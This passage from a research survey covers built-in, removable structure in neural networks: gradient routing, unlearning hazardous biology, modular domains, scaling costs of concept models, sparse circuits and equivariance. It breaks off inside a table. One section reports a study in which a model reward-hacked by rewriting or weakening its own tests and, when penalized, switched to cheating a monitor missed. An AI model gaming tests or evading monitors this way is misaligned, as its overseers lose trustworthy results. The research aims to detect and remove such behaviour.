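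Between 0.65% and 1.14% of the neurons in each model were selective for a language or for code. None of the 939,008 neurons was selective for a group of subjects, even though a simple classifier using a model's internal state could identify a question's subject group more than 85% of the time.

The researchers then switched off the 2% of neurons most associated with each category and compared the damage with switching off the same number at random. In Mistral-7B, switching off the Chinese neurons typically made the correct next token about 5,000 times less likely in Chinese text, but only about 1% less likely in English text. Switching off the neurons for a group of subjects lowered accuracy by an average of 12 to 18 percentage points on that group and 3 to 8 points on the others. Armstrong and colleagues call the subject results flat, though the larger drop on the targeted group looks more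 like weak specialization. Either way, deleting those neurons would not remove a subject cleanly.

They attribute this to the training data. Chinese and English text share few tokens, so training on one mostly changes different weights from training on the other. Biology and physics questions share most of their vocabulary and grammar, so their updates overlap. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by training models on different data. Measuring activity may also miss some structure. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) found that intervening on a small, carefully chosen set of components reduced a target capability more than intervening on random sets of the same size.

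Removing a part can also damage abilities other than the one it is labeled for. Switching off these models' code neurons lowered accuracy on school math problems by 16 to 24 points more than switching off random neurons did, even though the problems are written in English rather than code.

### Reserving weights in advance

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed choosing the location of a capability before training. Put simply, ordinary training calculates a gradient *g* for each weight *w*, which measures how the model's error would change if the weight changed. It then updates the weight by

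w ← w − ηg,

where η sets the size of the step. Gradient routing adds a factor *m* that depends on the training example:

w ← w − ηmg.

The example updates the weight as usual if *m* is 1 and leaves it unchanged if *m* is 0. A designer who wants to be able to remove a model's knowledge of biology can set *m* to 0 on biology examples for every weight outside a reserved group.

In one test, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers of a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting these neurons damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web text even more than its predictions of biology text, but a short round of training on web text repaired most of the general damage. After the model had also retrained on two biology examples, its loss was still higher than before the deletion, by 0.182 on biology text and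 0.032 on web text.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking, which also trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved weights. In their largest model, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. The table shows how the method handles each type of training text when biology is the subject to remove.

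| Training text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labeled as something else | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| Unlabeled | All | All |

After training, a program sets the reserved weights to zero.

The two methods also apply the mask at different points. Cloud and colleagues block the error signal partway through the network, which also changes the updates to weights further back. Shilov and colleagues calculate every gradient normally, then discard those for the weights they want to protect. In Shilov and colleagues' comparison, Cloud's method produced a final model only about as good as one trained on filtered data was a fifth of the way through training.

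### Why unlabeled examples settle in the reserved weights

If someone has labeled the biology articles, a simpler solution is to leave them out of the training text. This is called data filtering, and its weakness is that some text about biology goes unlabeled. An article on medicine may explain how cells work, and if it isn't filtered out, the whole model can learn from it.

With gradient routing, much of what the model learns from an article like this should still end up in the reserved weights. Cloud and colleagues call this *absorption*. The reserved weights first learn about cells from the labeled articles. When the model later trains on the medicine article, those weights help with the prediction, so the error is already small and the other weights have little left to learn.

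Suppose the next word in the article is "mitochondria". Training pushes up the score of the right word in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives it. If the reserved weights have raised *p* from 0.01 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.1 for every weight in the model. The reserved weights have this effect only if they take part in the prediction, which is why the middle column of the table matters.

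Some evidence suggests that absorption happens. When Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single dimension of a model's internal state, that dimension also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they hadn't routed. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. Without masking, Spanish stories produced much larger updates in the reserved weights than English ones. But in the other weights, updates from the two languages were about the same size, so update size doesn't fully explain how the method works.

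Shilov and colleagues used the same stories to measure leakage. They left some of the Spanish stories unlabeled, removed the reserved weights, and checked how well the model still predicted Spanish. They then calculated how much Spanish an ordinary model would have needed to do equally well. In one case, the model trained on 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens but, after the removal, predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000. Leakage is the second number divided by the first, or about 0.7% here. With data filtering, it would be 100% by definition.

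Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but these models are tiny, and Armstrong and colleagues found that ordinary models separate categories like Spanish and English on their own. Leakage may be worse for subjects that share a language.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Biology is a harder test. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, using an existing classifier to label the articles. They compared masking with a weak filter, which dropped only biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Their ordinary unlearning method was RMU, which fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its internal states on the unwanted subject.

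The table expresses what each model lost as a compute penalty. A penalty of 6% means the model is only as good as an ordinary one trained with 6% less computation. A high penalty is the goal for biology. The last column shows how much biology text each model needed to get back to the ordinary model's level.

| Method | General knowledge | Related subjects | Biology | Biology tokens to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
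| Selective gradient masking | 6% | 38% | 99% | 92 million |
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 95–96% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 95–96% | 92 million |
| RMU | – | – | – | 13 million |

(The paper gives the 6% figure as 5% in some places. The filters have negative penalties because they spent the training time they saved on other articles.)

The relearning figures are the best evidence that masking removes knowledge rather than hiding it. The training text contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the model needed about two-thirds as much again to recover. It might have relearned slowly partly because it was weaker in general, so Shilov and colleagues also compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same level of general knowledge. In that comparison, it took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model. However, it relearned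 faster at first, which suggests that masking had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

Specificity was worse: the 38% penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment is a large side effect when the goal is to remove only biology. All of these results measure how well the model predicts text, not whether it can answer questions or help with a dangerous task.

A developer might want to give trusted users the full model and everyone else the reduced one. This doesn't work with the standard settings, because even the full model was poor at biology, with a penalty of 85%. Looser masking cut the full model's penalty to 30%, while the reduced model's penalty was still 88%.

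### Several removable domains in one model

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces GRAM, a method for serving several versions of one model. Each layer has a large core MLP that is always on and a small extra MLP, called a module, for each domain. Training on text from a domain always updates that domain's module but only sometimes updates the core. During training on general text, GRAM sometimes switches on a random module so that the core learns to work with or without the modules.

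Their main model has 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With four modules, a single training run gives 16 combinations of modules, whereas data filtering would need a separate model for each. They tested up to 20 modules in small models trained on children's stories. The largest model they trained with the method has 5 billion parameters.

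The table gives results for the small story models with four removable topics. A score of 1 means the model is as good as a fully trained ordinary model, and 0.8 means it is as good as one that has completed 80% of its training. The last column gives results after the researchers briefly fine-tuned each model on the removed topics.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
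|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters added later | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models score 0.78 on topics they were never trained on, because a story about aliens uses much the same language as any other children's story. We should therefore expect removal to do no more than match that score, and GRAM matches it.

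The third row shows a simpler design, in which Roland and colleagues trained a model without the removable topics, froze it, and then trained a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, for each topic. In the 800-million-parameter test, adapters did about as well as GRAM and filtering. So when the labels are complete, a developer may not need to route gradients during the original training.

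GRAM's modules worked well together, while performance generally dropped when more than one adapter was on. GRAM also coped much better with missing labels. When only half the training text had labels, it scored 0.60 on removed domains (lower is better), compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. This result would be expected from absorption, but Roland and colleagues haven't tested that explanation directly. They also don't know whether the separation survives later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions.

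### What removal can correct

Removal suits unwanted capabilities that someone anticipated before training. It can't update a model's knowledge of who is prime minister, because zeroing weights removes knowledge without adding any. It also can't fix a shortcut that nobody noticed before training, because no reserved part would contain it. Shilov and colleagues expect their method, like data filtering, to be vulnerable to people supplying the missing information in the prompt.

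The domain can sometimes be chosen after the original training. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, moved hazardous knowledge into removable parts of three already trained models with 26 to 35 billion parameters. All three are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them. No one had assigned the experts to particular subjects before this work.

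In each layer, Jin and colleagues copied the eight experts used most for biology text relative to general text, and weakened the originals. They continued training, using biology text to update only the copies and general text to update only the originals. They then deleted the copies and applied a light version of RMU to what remained.

The cleanup mattered a great deal. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%, deleting the copies lowered Qwen3.5's score only from 83.2% to 62.9%. The same cleanup without any deletion lowered it to 41.6%, and the two together to 32.4%. The advantage of moving the knowledge appeared mainly after further training on 250 million tokens of general instructions:

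| Version of Qwen3.5 | Before further training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
| Cleanup only | 41.6% | 78.8% |
| Copies deleted, then cleanup | 32.4% | 63.0% |
| Same, with copies reattached during further training | 32.4% | 42.8% |

Jin and colleagues emphasize the last row, where the copies absorb whatever hazardous knowledge the training brings back and the developer then deletes the copies again. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the copies, so the third row better shows what happens after release. The instructions also left out life science, so someone trying to restore the knowledge might recover more.

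As with the Wikipedia model, accuracy fell on neighboring subjects. In another of the three models, accuracy on ordinary biology and health questions was 68.2% after the full procedure, compared with 85.8% after the cleanup alone. On other subjects the difference was only one point.

### Confining unwanted behavior

Labels can also mark a behavior instead of a subject. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to solve number puzzles and return code that tests its own answer. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, or in subtler ways, such as removing one of the checks. A monitor caught only the replaced tests.

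When the researchers penalized the cheating that the monitor caught, the model switched to removing the check in about 26% of its answers. With gradient routing, they did not change the reward and let the flagged answers update only a removable adapter. Avoiding the monitor earned no extra reward, so the model kept cheating in the obvious way, in up to 38% of its answers. Deleting the adapter reduced cheating of every kind to nearly zero, and the model still solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. The same training without routing left cheating at about 22%.

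This method comes closer to correcting a fault that nobody had fully described, but the monitor still has to catch part of the fault during training. The method fails if the cheating the monitor catches has too little in common with the cheating it misses. Removing the adapter can also remove useful skills, because training on unflagged answers updates the adapter too.

The correction may have gone too far in a 32-billion-parameter model. When Ward and colleagues told the model to cheat on 99 coding tasks, it never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered examples cheated on about 30% of them. They point out that a developer may not want a model to ignore its instructions.

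## What does built-in structure cost in capability?

A small model trained on Wikipedia with some weights reserved for biology was only as good at general knowledge as an ordinary model trained with 6% less computation. Many people would accept that loss for a model that is easier to correct, but only if it stays near 6% as models grow.

### How to measure the cost

Researchers can compare a structured model with a dense one by training both on the same text (equal data) or with the same total number of arithmetic operations (equal compute). Comparing at equal data favors the structured model if its extra parts add computation for every word. At equal compute, a model with such parts has to be smaller or be trained on less text.

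The usual measure of a language model is its loss. A loss of 2.72 corresponds to a typical probability of 6.6% for the right token, and a loss of 2.61 to 7.4%. Over a wide range, loss falls with training compute *C* roughly as

loss = aC^(−b).

Fitting this curve to small models of each kind shows whether the penalty is fixed or grows with scale. Suppose a structured model always needs twice as much compute as a dense one to reach the same loss. If *b* is 0.06, the structured model's loss is 2^0.06 ≈ 1.04 times the dense model's at any equal amount of compute. Plotted against compute on logarithmic axes, the two models' losses form parallel lines.

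Suppose the two models start level, but *b* is 0.05 for the structured model and 0.06 for the dense one. After a millionfold increase in compute, the structured model needs 16 times as much compute to match the dense one. So a small difference in slope matters far more than a small gap between the lines, and it is harder to measure.

### The Guide Labs scaling study

Guide Labs, the developer of Steerling-8B, first claimed in December 2025 that interpretability reduces capability by a fixed amount. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) compares two types of language model at three sizes, each with and without a concept module. The lines fitted to the results with and without the module were nearly parallel, and the paper describes interpretability as "a fixed tax". But both models in each pair had the same transformer layers and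 training data, so the module made the concept model larger.

Guide Labs' June 2026 report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, compared models at equal compute instead. The four families it covered were ordinary models that predict the next word, diffusion models like Steerling, and a version of each with concepts. For each family, Guide Labs set four compute budgets and trained models of four to six sizes at each budget, with the smaller models trained on more text. A model that is too small can't learn enough from the text, and one that is too large uses up the compute before it has trained on enough text. A curve fitted to the results at each budget gives the best model size and the lowest loss for that budget.

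Compute budgets ranged from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations for the dense families and from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ for the concept families. In the table of fits, the size exponent measures how fast the best model size grows with compute, and the fitted limit is the loss predicted for unlimited compute.

| Family | Loss exponent *b* | Fall in loss per tenfold compute | Size exponent | Fitted limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
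| Next-word, dense | 0.060 | 12.9% | 0.528 | 1.857 |
| Next-word, concepts | 0.070 | 14.9% | 0.621 | 1.193 |
| Diffusion, dense | 0.053 | 11.5% | 0.632 | 2.658 |
| Diffusion, concepts | 0.072 | 15.3% | 0.503 | 1.942 |

Guide Labs concludes that building concepts into a model shifts its scaling exponents by a small amount that is fixed for each type of model, and that the loss in capability doesn't grow with scale.

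### Why the curves favor concepts

Taken literally, the table implies that the concept models improve faster than the dense ones, by more than the margins of error, and would eventually overtake them. With unlimited compute, the next-word model with concepts would beat its dense counterpart by 0.66. It is hard to see why expressing predictions through concepts would make English that much more predictable.

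Guide Labs gives a more plausible explanation. Every model in the study has the same 33,732 named concepts. The concept module accounts for 89% of the parameters in the smallest model, which has about 10 million parameters without it. That share falls to 55% at 85 million, 12% at 1.5 billion and 4% at 8 billion. Much of the small models' compute therefore goes to a concept module that doesn't work well at their size, and this disadvantage shrinks as the models grow.

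A made-up example shows how this distorts the slope. Suppose a dense model's loss falls from 3.00 to 2.61 when its compute increases tenfold. The concept module adds 0.30 to the loss at the smaller budget and 0.10 at the larger one, so the concept model's loss falls from 3.30 to 2.71. The concept model is worse at both budgets, but its line is steeper. Extending both lines by another factor of ten gives 2.27 for the dense model and 2.23 for the concept model. The concept model appears better there only because the module added more loss at the smaller budget than at the larger one.

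The size exponents are no clearer. Adding concepts raises the exponent for next-word models and lowers it for diffusion models. But an appendix to the report gives the exponent for diffusion models with concepts as 0.686 in its text and 0.503 in its table, and the higher figure would mean that concepts raise the exponent there too.

The compute budgets of the dense and concept models also overlap only over a narrow range, from about 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ operations. The study is reasonable evidence that the penalty doesn't grow quickly within that range, but it doesn't show whether the penalty is fixed or grows slowly.

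### The 8B model

Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times the largest budget in the study. A straight line through the small concept models predicted a loss of 2.25 for it. Guide Labs also fitted a curve that levels off,

loss = L∞ + A/Pᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

where *P* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and L∞ the fitted limit. This curve predicted 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72.

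An error of 0.11 is small for such a long extrapolation, but even on the steep slope fitted to the small models, lowering the loss from 2.72 to 2.61 would take about 1.8 times as much compute. The concept module may not be responsible for the gap, because Steerling also differed in its mix of training text and its schedule for masking words. That schedule had looked slightly better in a small test, but in the full run it hid too much of the text, and the model's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell by about a quarter from its peak. A second round of training with a different schedule and better data more than reversed the drop.

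The prediction also applies only to concept models. It shows that Steerling performs roughly as well as expected for a model of its kind. Measuring how much capability the concepts take away would require comparing Steerling with a dense model trained in the same way, and Guide Labs did not train one at this size. Doing so would be expensive, since Steerling's initial training alone took about 161,000 GPU-hours.

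Guide Labs instead compared Steerling with six open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling averaged 51.6 on seven benchmarks, about 10% below the other models' average of 57.8. Steerling beat Llama 2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3) but trailed Llama 3 8B (60.0) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3). LLaDA 8B, which is also a diffusion model, scored 61.8. It matched Steerling at completing everyday scenarios but did much better on school math problems (70.3 against 44.4).

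These results rule out a catastrophic loss of capability. We can learn little else from them, because the models differ in training text and compute as well as in whether they have built-in concepts. Steerling might have scored the same or several points higher without its concept module.

Some smaller tests did change one thing at a time. Adding the training phases that teach Steerling to respond to steering barely changed its scores on five benchmarks. Removing the residual, the part of the model's internal state that the concepts don't account for, reduced capability more. Guide Labs kept the residual because of this loss, even though removing it would have sent all of the output through the concept module. The small loss in capability that Guide Labs reports is therefore for a design that lets some information bypass the concepts.

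### Does the structure improve with scale?

Guide Labs also tracked four measures of structure, and all four improved with compute in the small models. The table compares the values predicted for Steerling from the small diffusion models with the actual values.

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting labeled concepts (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between named and discovered concepts (lower is better) | 2.190 | 1.550 |
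| Share of output passing through concepts | 0.919 | 0.876 |
| Match between a concept's name and its typical words, from 1 to 5 | 3.870 | 3.770 |

The predictions are close, although the curves used to make them explain only 52% to 73% of the variation between small models. The error in the third row is larger than it looks, because predicting that 91.9% of the output would pass through concepts means predicting that 8.1% would bypass them. The actual figure was 12.4%, about 50% more.

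The share can also overstate how much the concepts contribute, because it adds up the sizes of the contributions and ignores their signs. If the named concepts raise a word's score by 5, the discovered concepts lower it by 5 and the residual raises it by 1, the measure attributes 10/11, or 91%, of the output to the concepts. But the concepts' contributions cancel out, and the net change in the score comes from the residual.

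The result in the second row was better than predicted, but scale may not be the reason. Overlap between the two kinds of concept rose sharply in the last third of Steerling's initial training. Guide Labs then changed the part of the loss that penalizes overlap, and the figure of 1.55 was measured after that change.

None of the four measures tests whether overriding a concept fixes a mistake. Before Steerling's second round of training, 85.1% of its output already went through concepts, and it scored 3.73 for matching names to words. But about a third of the concepts in a steering test never became active. So a model can do well on these measures and still be hard to control.

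### Structure without labels

A designer can also limit how many connections a network has and let training determine what the remaining ones do. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept until only about one in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. With so few connections per neuron, a model is less able to spread one concept across many neurons.

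They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or *circuit*, that could still do the task when every other part was frozen at its average value. At equal overall loss, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models.

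The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another identifies whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network in total, so anyone changing them would have to check the other 32 for side effects. A circuit that counts nested brackets is less self-contained, and its six main channels have 283 connections.

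Understanding the bracket circuit revealed a fault. The model judges how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal over all the text so far, so a long list should dilute the signal. Gao and colleagues confirmed that long lists made the model close too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Similarly, the dense Pong agents had the shortcut that researchers first noticed in a structured agent. Gao and colleagues used the bracket fault to predict errors but didn't try to repair it.

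Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Hardware is part of the reason. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on solid blocks of numbers but only about 60 trillion on anything else, and a sparse model's nonzero weights are too scattered to form solid blocks. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

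Making a model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both its loss and its circuits. However, keeping circuits simple proved difficult beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

One way to avoid losing capability is to keep a dense model and use a sparse one as a guide to it. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, together with linear maps that translate between their internal states. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other type. Changing the signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

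Other kinds of sparsity may reduce capability less. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that limit how many earlier words each attention head reads, and reports that performance stays close to the original model's. This limit makes it easier to trace where information comes from, but leaves the other weights as dense as before.

### Are the small circuits real?

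A small circuit is useful for correction only if it reflects how the full model works. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with simple English sentences. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but only some sparse models did on the third.

Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search still found a circuit that was over 95% accurate, though it had about 30 parts, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". So the search can assemble a circuit for a task the model never learned.

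Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The search for circuits used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by looking at either name. The full model was also right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, which means it was mostly using the correct name. But many of the circuits almost always failed on those sentences. Someone who edited the model based on one of these circuits would be changing a part the model doesn't rely on. Drori blames the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training.

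In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied one weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They set a weight to zero and recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "the word is *import* or *from*". To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the lost performance came back. A rule passed if this reliably recovered at least 75% of the loss on new text and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

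| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most informative, since they share an architecture and training text. Sparsity made individual weights about six times as likely to have a simple description, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still had none. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, and a person editing the model needs to know what the weight does as well.

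### Labels, lists and detectors

Built-in structure can require extensive labeling, which the loss doesn't measure. Koh and colleagues' bird models needed about 1.3 million attribute labels. A language model with 24 billion parameters wrote about 500 million tags for Steerling, and a smaller model later labeled 1.24 trillion tokens of training text.

The scaling study leaves labeling out of its compute figures. The labeling model has about 0.6 billion parameters, and running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. Labeling the text would therefore have taken about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, or 2% of the compute used to train Steerling. That is a small addition for a large model, and other models can reuse the labels. The quality of the labels is harder to judge, because although 97.5% of the original tags were acceptable in Guide Labs' checks, a tag passed even if it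 was only loosely related to the passage.

A more lasting drawback is that developers must choose the list of concepts before training. If the model later develops a fault that no concept describes, a person has nothing to override. Adding a concept would require labeling text for it and training the model further. Guide Labs says its current concepts mostly describe what a text is about, so they may not help with faults such as flattery or overconfidence.

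A longer list would help, but it would also make the module larger. Guide Labs expects the current module to take up less than 1% of the parameters in the largest models. That assumes the list doesn't grow, but the company hopes to reach millions of concepts. Each named concept in Steerling has two vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a million named concepts would need about 8.2 billion parameters, as many as the rest of the model. Compression could reduce that number. Guide Labs already compresses its discovered concepts, which made that part of the module about 15 times smaller. In a small test, though, this lowered the share of output passing through concepts from about 90% to 80%.

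Systems that reason about named objects have a similar hidden requirement, a way to find the objects. SCoBots avoided having to detect them by reading the game's memory, which isn't possible when the input comes from a camera. PoE-World used a detector patched by hand for each game.

### Costs compared

The table uses different measures of lost capability, so its rows can't be ranked against each other. Only the rows for birds, reserved weights and sparse weights are based on reasonably close comparisons with dense models.

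| Structure | Measured cost in capability | Other costs | Largest tested scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts, bird photographs | 19.9–24.3% errors, against 17.5% for a dense model | 1.3 million labels | 200 species |
| Named concepts, language model | Unknown at full size, with no dense twin | Labels for 1.24 trillion tokens and a fixed list | 8 billion parameters |
| Object lists | None visible in Pong, but lower scores in some games after people removed information | Object detector or access to game memory | Atari games |
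| Learned slots | None visible early in training | Slots have no names | Eight tasks, some with simulated robots |
| Rules over learned symbols | About 3 points on driving actions when labels improve the symbols | Written rules and concept labels | Driving scenes with 21 concepts |
| Programs as world models | −12.3 in Pong, against 17.0 for a dense agent with far more practice | Object detector for each game | Atari and ARC-AGI-3 games |
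| External fact table | None on factual tests, where lookups raised scores | Marking facts in the training text | 382 million parameters trained from scratch |
| Reserved weights | 6% of compute on general knowledge, 38% on related subjects | Labels for each domain | 5 billion parameters, or 35 billion when added after training |
| Mostly zero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Searching for circuits | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |

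## Does structure persist or dissolve as models grow?

Researchers have tested most kinds of built-in structure only in small models or simple settings. In larger systems, designers might leave the structure out because a general network does better without it. If they keep it, the model might learn to bypass it. Dense models might also form similar structure on their own, which would reduce the need to build it in.

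### What AlphaFold dropped and kept

AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, had a lot of geometry built in. It gave each amino acid, the building block of a protein, a position and an orientation in space. The part that produced the final shape was also *equivariant*, meaning that rotating the input rotates the output in the same way. For a model *f*, an input *x* and any rotation *g*,

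f(g·x) = g·f(x).

The equation holds whatever values the weights have. If someone edits an equivariant model's weights to fix an error on a molecule in one orientation, the architecture guarantees that the same edit fixes it in every other orientation.

AlphaFold 3 gave up this guarantee. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) describe its new final stage in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. This stage starts from random atom coordinates and gradually removes the noise, without using orientations or equivariance. They had already found that removing most of the old stage's complexity reduced AlphaFold 2's accuracy only modestly. The old description was also awkward for the drugs, ions and DNA that the new program had to handle.

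Abramson and colleagues kept another piece of structure, a grid with an entry for every pair of units in the molecule. AlphaFold 3 relies on this grid more than its predecessor did, since nearly all the information about related proteins now has to pass through it. The new final stage invented plausible shapes for regions that have no fixed shape. They greatly reduced this fault with data, by adding training examples predicted by an earlier AlphaFold.

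Designers still disagree about whether to keep the grid. *SimpleFold* (2025) drops it and uses standard transformer blocks, though it takes its input from a pretrained protein language model. Other models keep the grid and its triangle operations, which update the entry for one pair using the entries that link each member to a third. *Triangles Are All You Need* (Moradzadeh, Fauber and colleagues, 2026) makes these operations more efficient and still calls them "core operations in protein structure models".

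### Does built-in symmetry still help with more compute?

*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one at predicting how solid objects move when they fall and collide. The equivariant model's error was about half the ordinary model's at every compute budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. The ordinary model would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its error, according to the curve fitted to its results.

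The equivariant model's advantage is smaller in practice. Two models trained with the same number of operations could differ by a factor of ten in actual training time, partly because the equivariant software made poor use of the hardware. The ordinary model might also catch up eventually. Its fitted exponent is 0.268, compared with 0.236 for the equivariant model, which would close the gap at around 10²⁷ operations. But the margins of error overlap, so the gap could equally well stay the same or grow.

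Even the ordinary transformer was built to treat objects as units. Half of its attention heads could attend only within a single object, and the last step forced each object to move as one rigid piece. Brehmer and colleagues gave both models these features because they improved the results.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a larger effect when they trained models to predict the forces between atoms. The exponent itself depended on how much symmetry the architecture had:

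| Architecture | Exponent | Fall in loss per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|
| No built-in rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN, which tracks directions | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC, which uses distances and angles | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN, which tracks more complex geometry | 0.403 | 60% |

The architectures differ in other ways too, but increasing the geometric detail within eSEN also improved its exponent. Penalizing the ordinary model during training for breaking the symmetry did not improve its exponent, and each example took six times as much compute. The comparison is weaker because ordinary transformers were unstable on this task, so the model without symmetry was an older type of network.

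These results go against the strongest reading of Sutton's bitter lesson, though practice is moving away from built-in structure. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, describes relaxing or dropping built-in symmetry as a re-emerging pattern, particularly for molecules, and cites work suggesting that exact symmetry may hinder scaling. Rotational symmetry is also an unusually favorable case for built-in structure, because the laws of physics are the same in every direction, whereas a list of bird attributes or text topics is only someone's guess at what matters.

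### Slots against pretrained vision models

General vision models are much better than they were in 2020 and now compete with slots. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) argue that finding objects no longer requires slots, because programs that outline objects already do it well. On synthetic scenes with 11 to 23 objects, the best slot model scored 29.9 out of 100 for how well its outlines overlapped the true ones, and the general-purpose program SAM scored 69.7. The comparison is unequal because SAM was trained on images with outlined objects and the slot models weren't, but a designer who only needs to find the objects can use either.

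Rubinstein and colleagues then used the outlines to correct a shortcut. In the simplest version, a program grays out everything except one object before an existing classifier receives the image, so the classifier can't rely on the background. On images with misleading backgrounds, the classifier reached 78.5% accuracy with outlines from a segmentation program and 71.5% with outlines from slots. The hard part is choosing which object to classify. One of their selection methods picks the object that makes the right answer most likely, so its results show only what perfect selection could achieve.

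Slots might still help with unfamiliar combinations, such as a blue cube when training included only red cubes and blue spheres. Kapl, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues tested this in *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026), using questions about rendered scenes. Their dense representation came from DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer that describes an image as 256 vectors, one per small patch. Their slot model compressed the same features into seven slots. A second network, in a small and a larger version, then answered the questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers about combinations left out of training, for the dataset where slots helped most.

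| Combinations in training | Small network, dense | Small network, slots | Larger network, dense | Larger network, slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 69.5 | 76.5 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| 40% | 58.8 | 71.1 | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| 20% | 50.0 | 55.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 |

Kapl and colleagues conclude that slots are superior in harder settings. This holds for the small network, although the lead on the other two datasets was never more than 1.6 points. With the larger network, the slots' lead in the hardest setting was only 0 to 0.4 points on all three datasets. The slots reached that result with about a third of the compute for answering questions, not counting the compute for training the slots.

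If slots help mainly when the rest of the system is small, they should lose their value as it grows. *Lost in the Slots* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) found roughly this when connecting slots and dense features to pretrained language models. The table compares DINOv2's dense features with whichever of three slot models did best, using versions of the language model Qwen2.5. CV-Bench tests visual skills such as judging where things are, and MME is a broader test scored on a larger scale.

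| Language model | CV-Bench, dense | CV-Bench, best slots | MME, dense | MME, best slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
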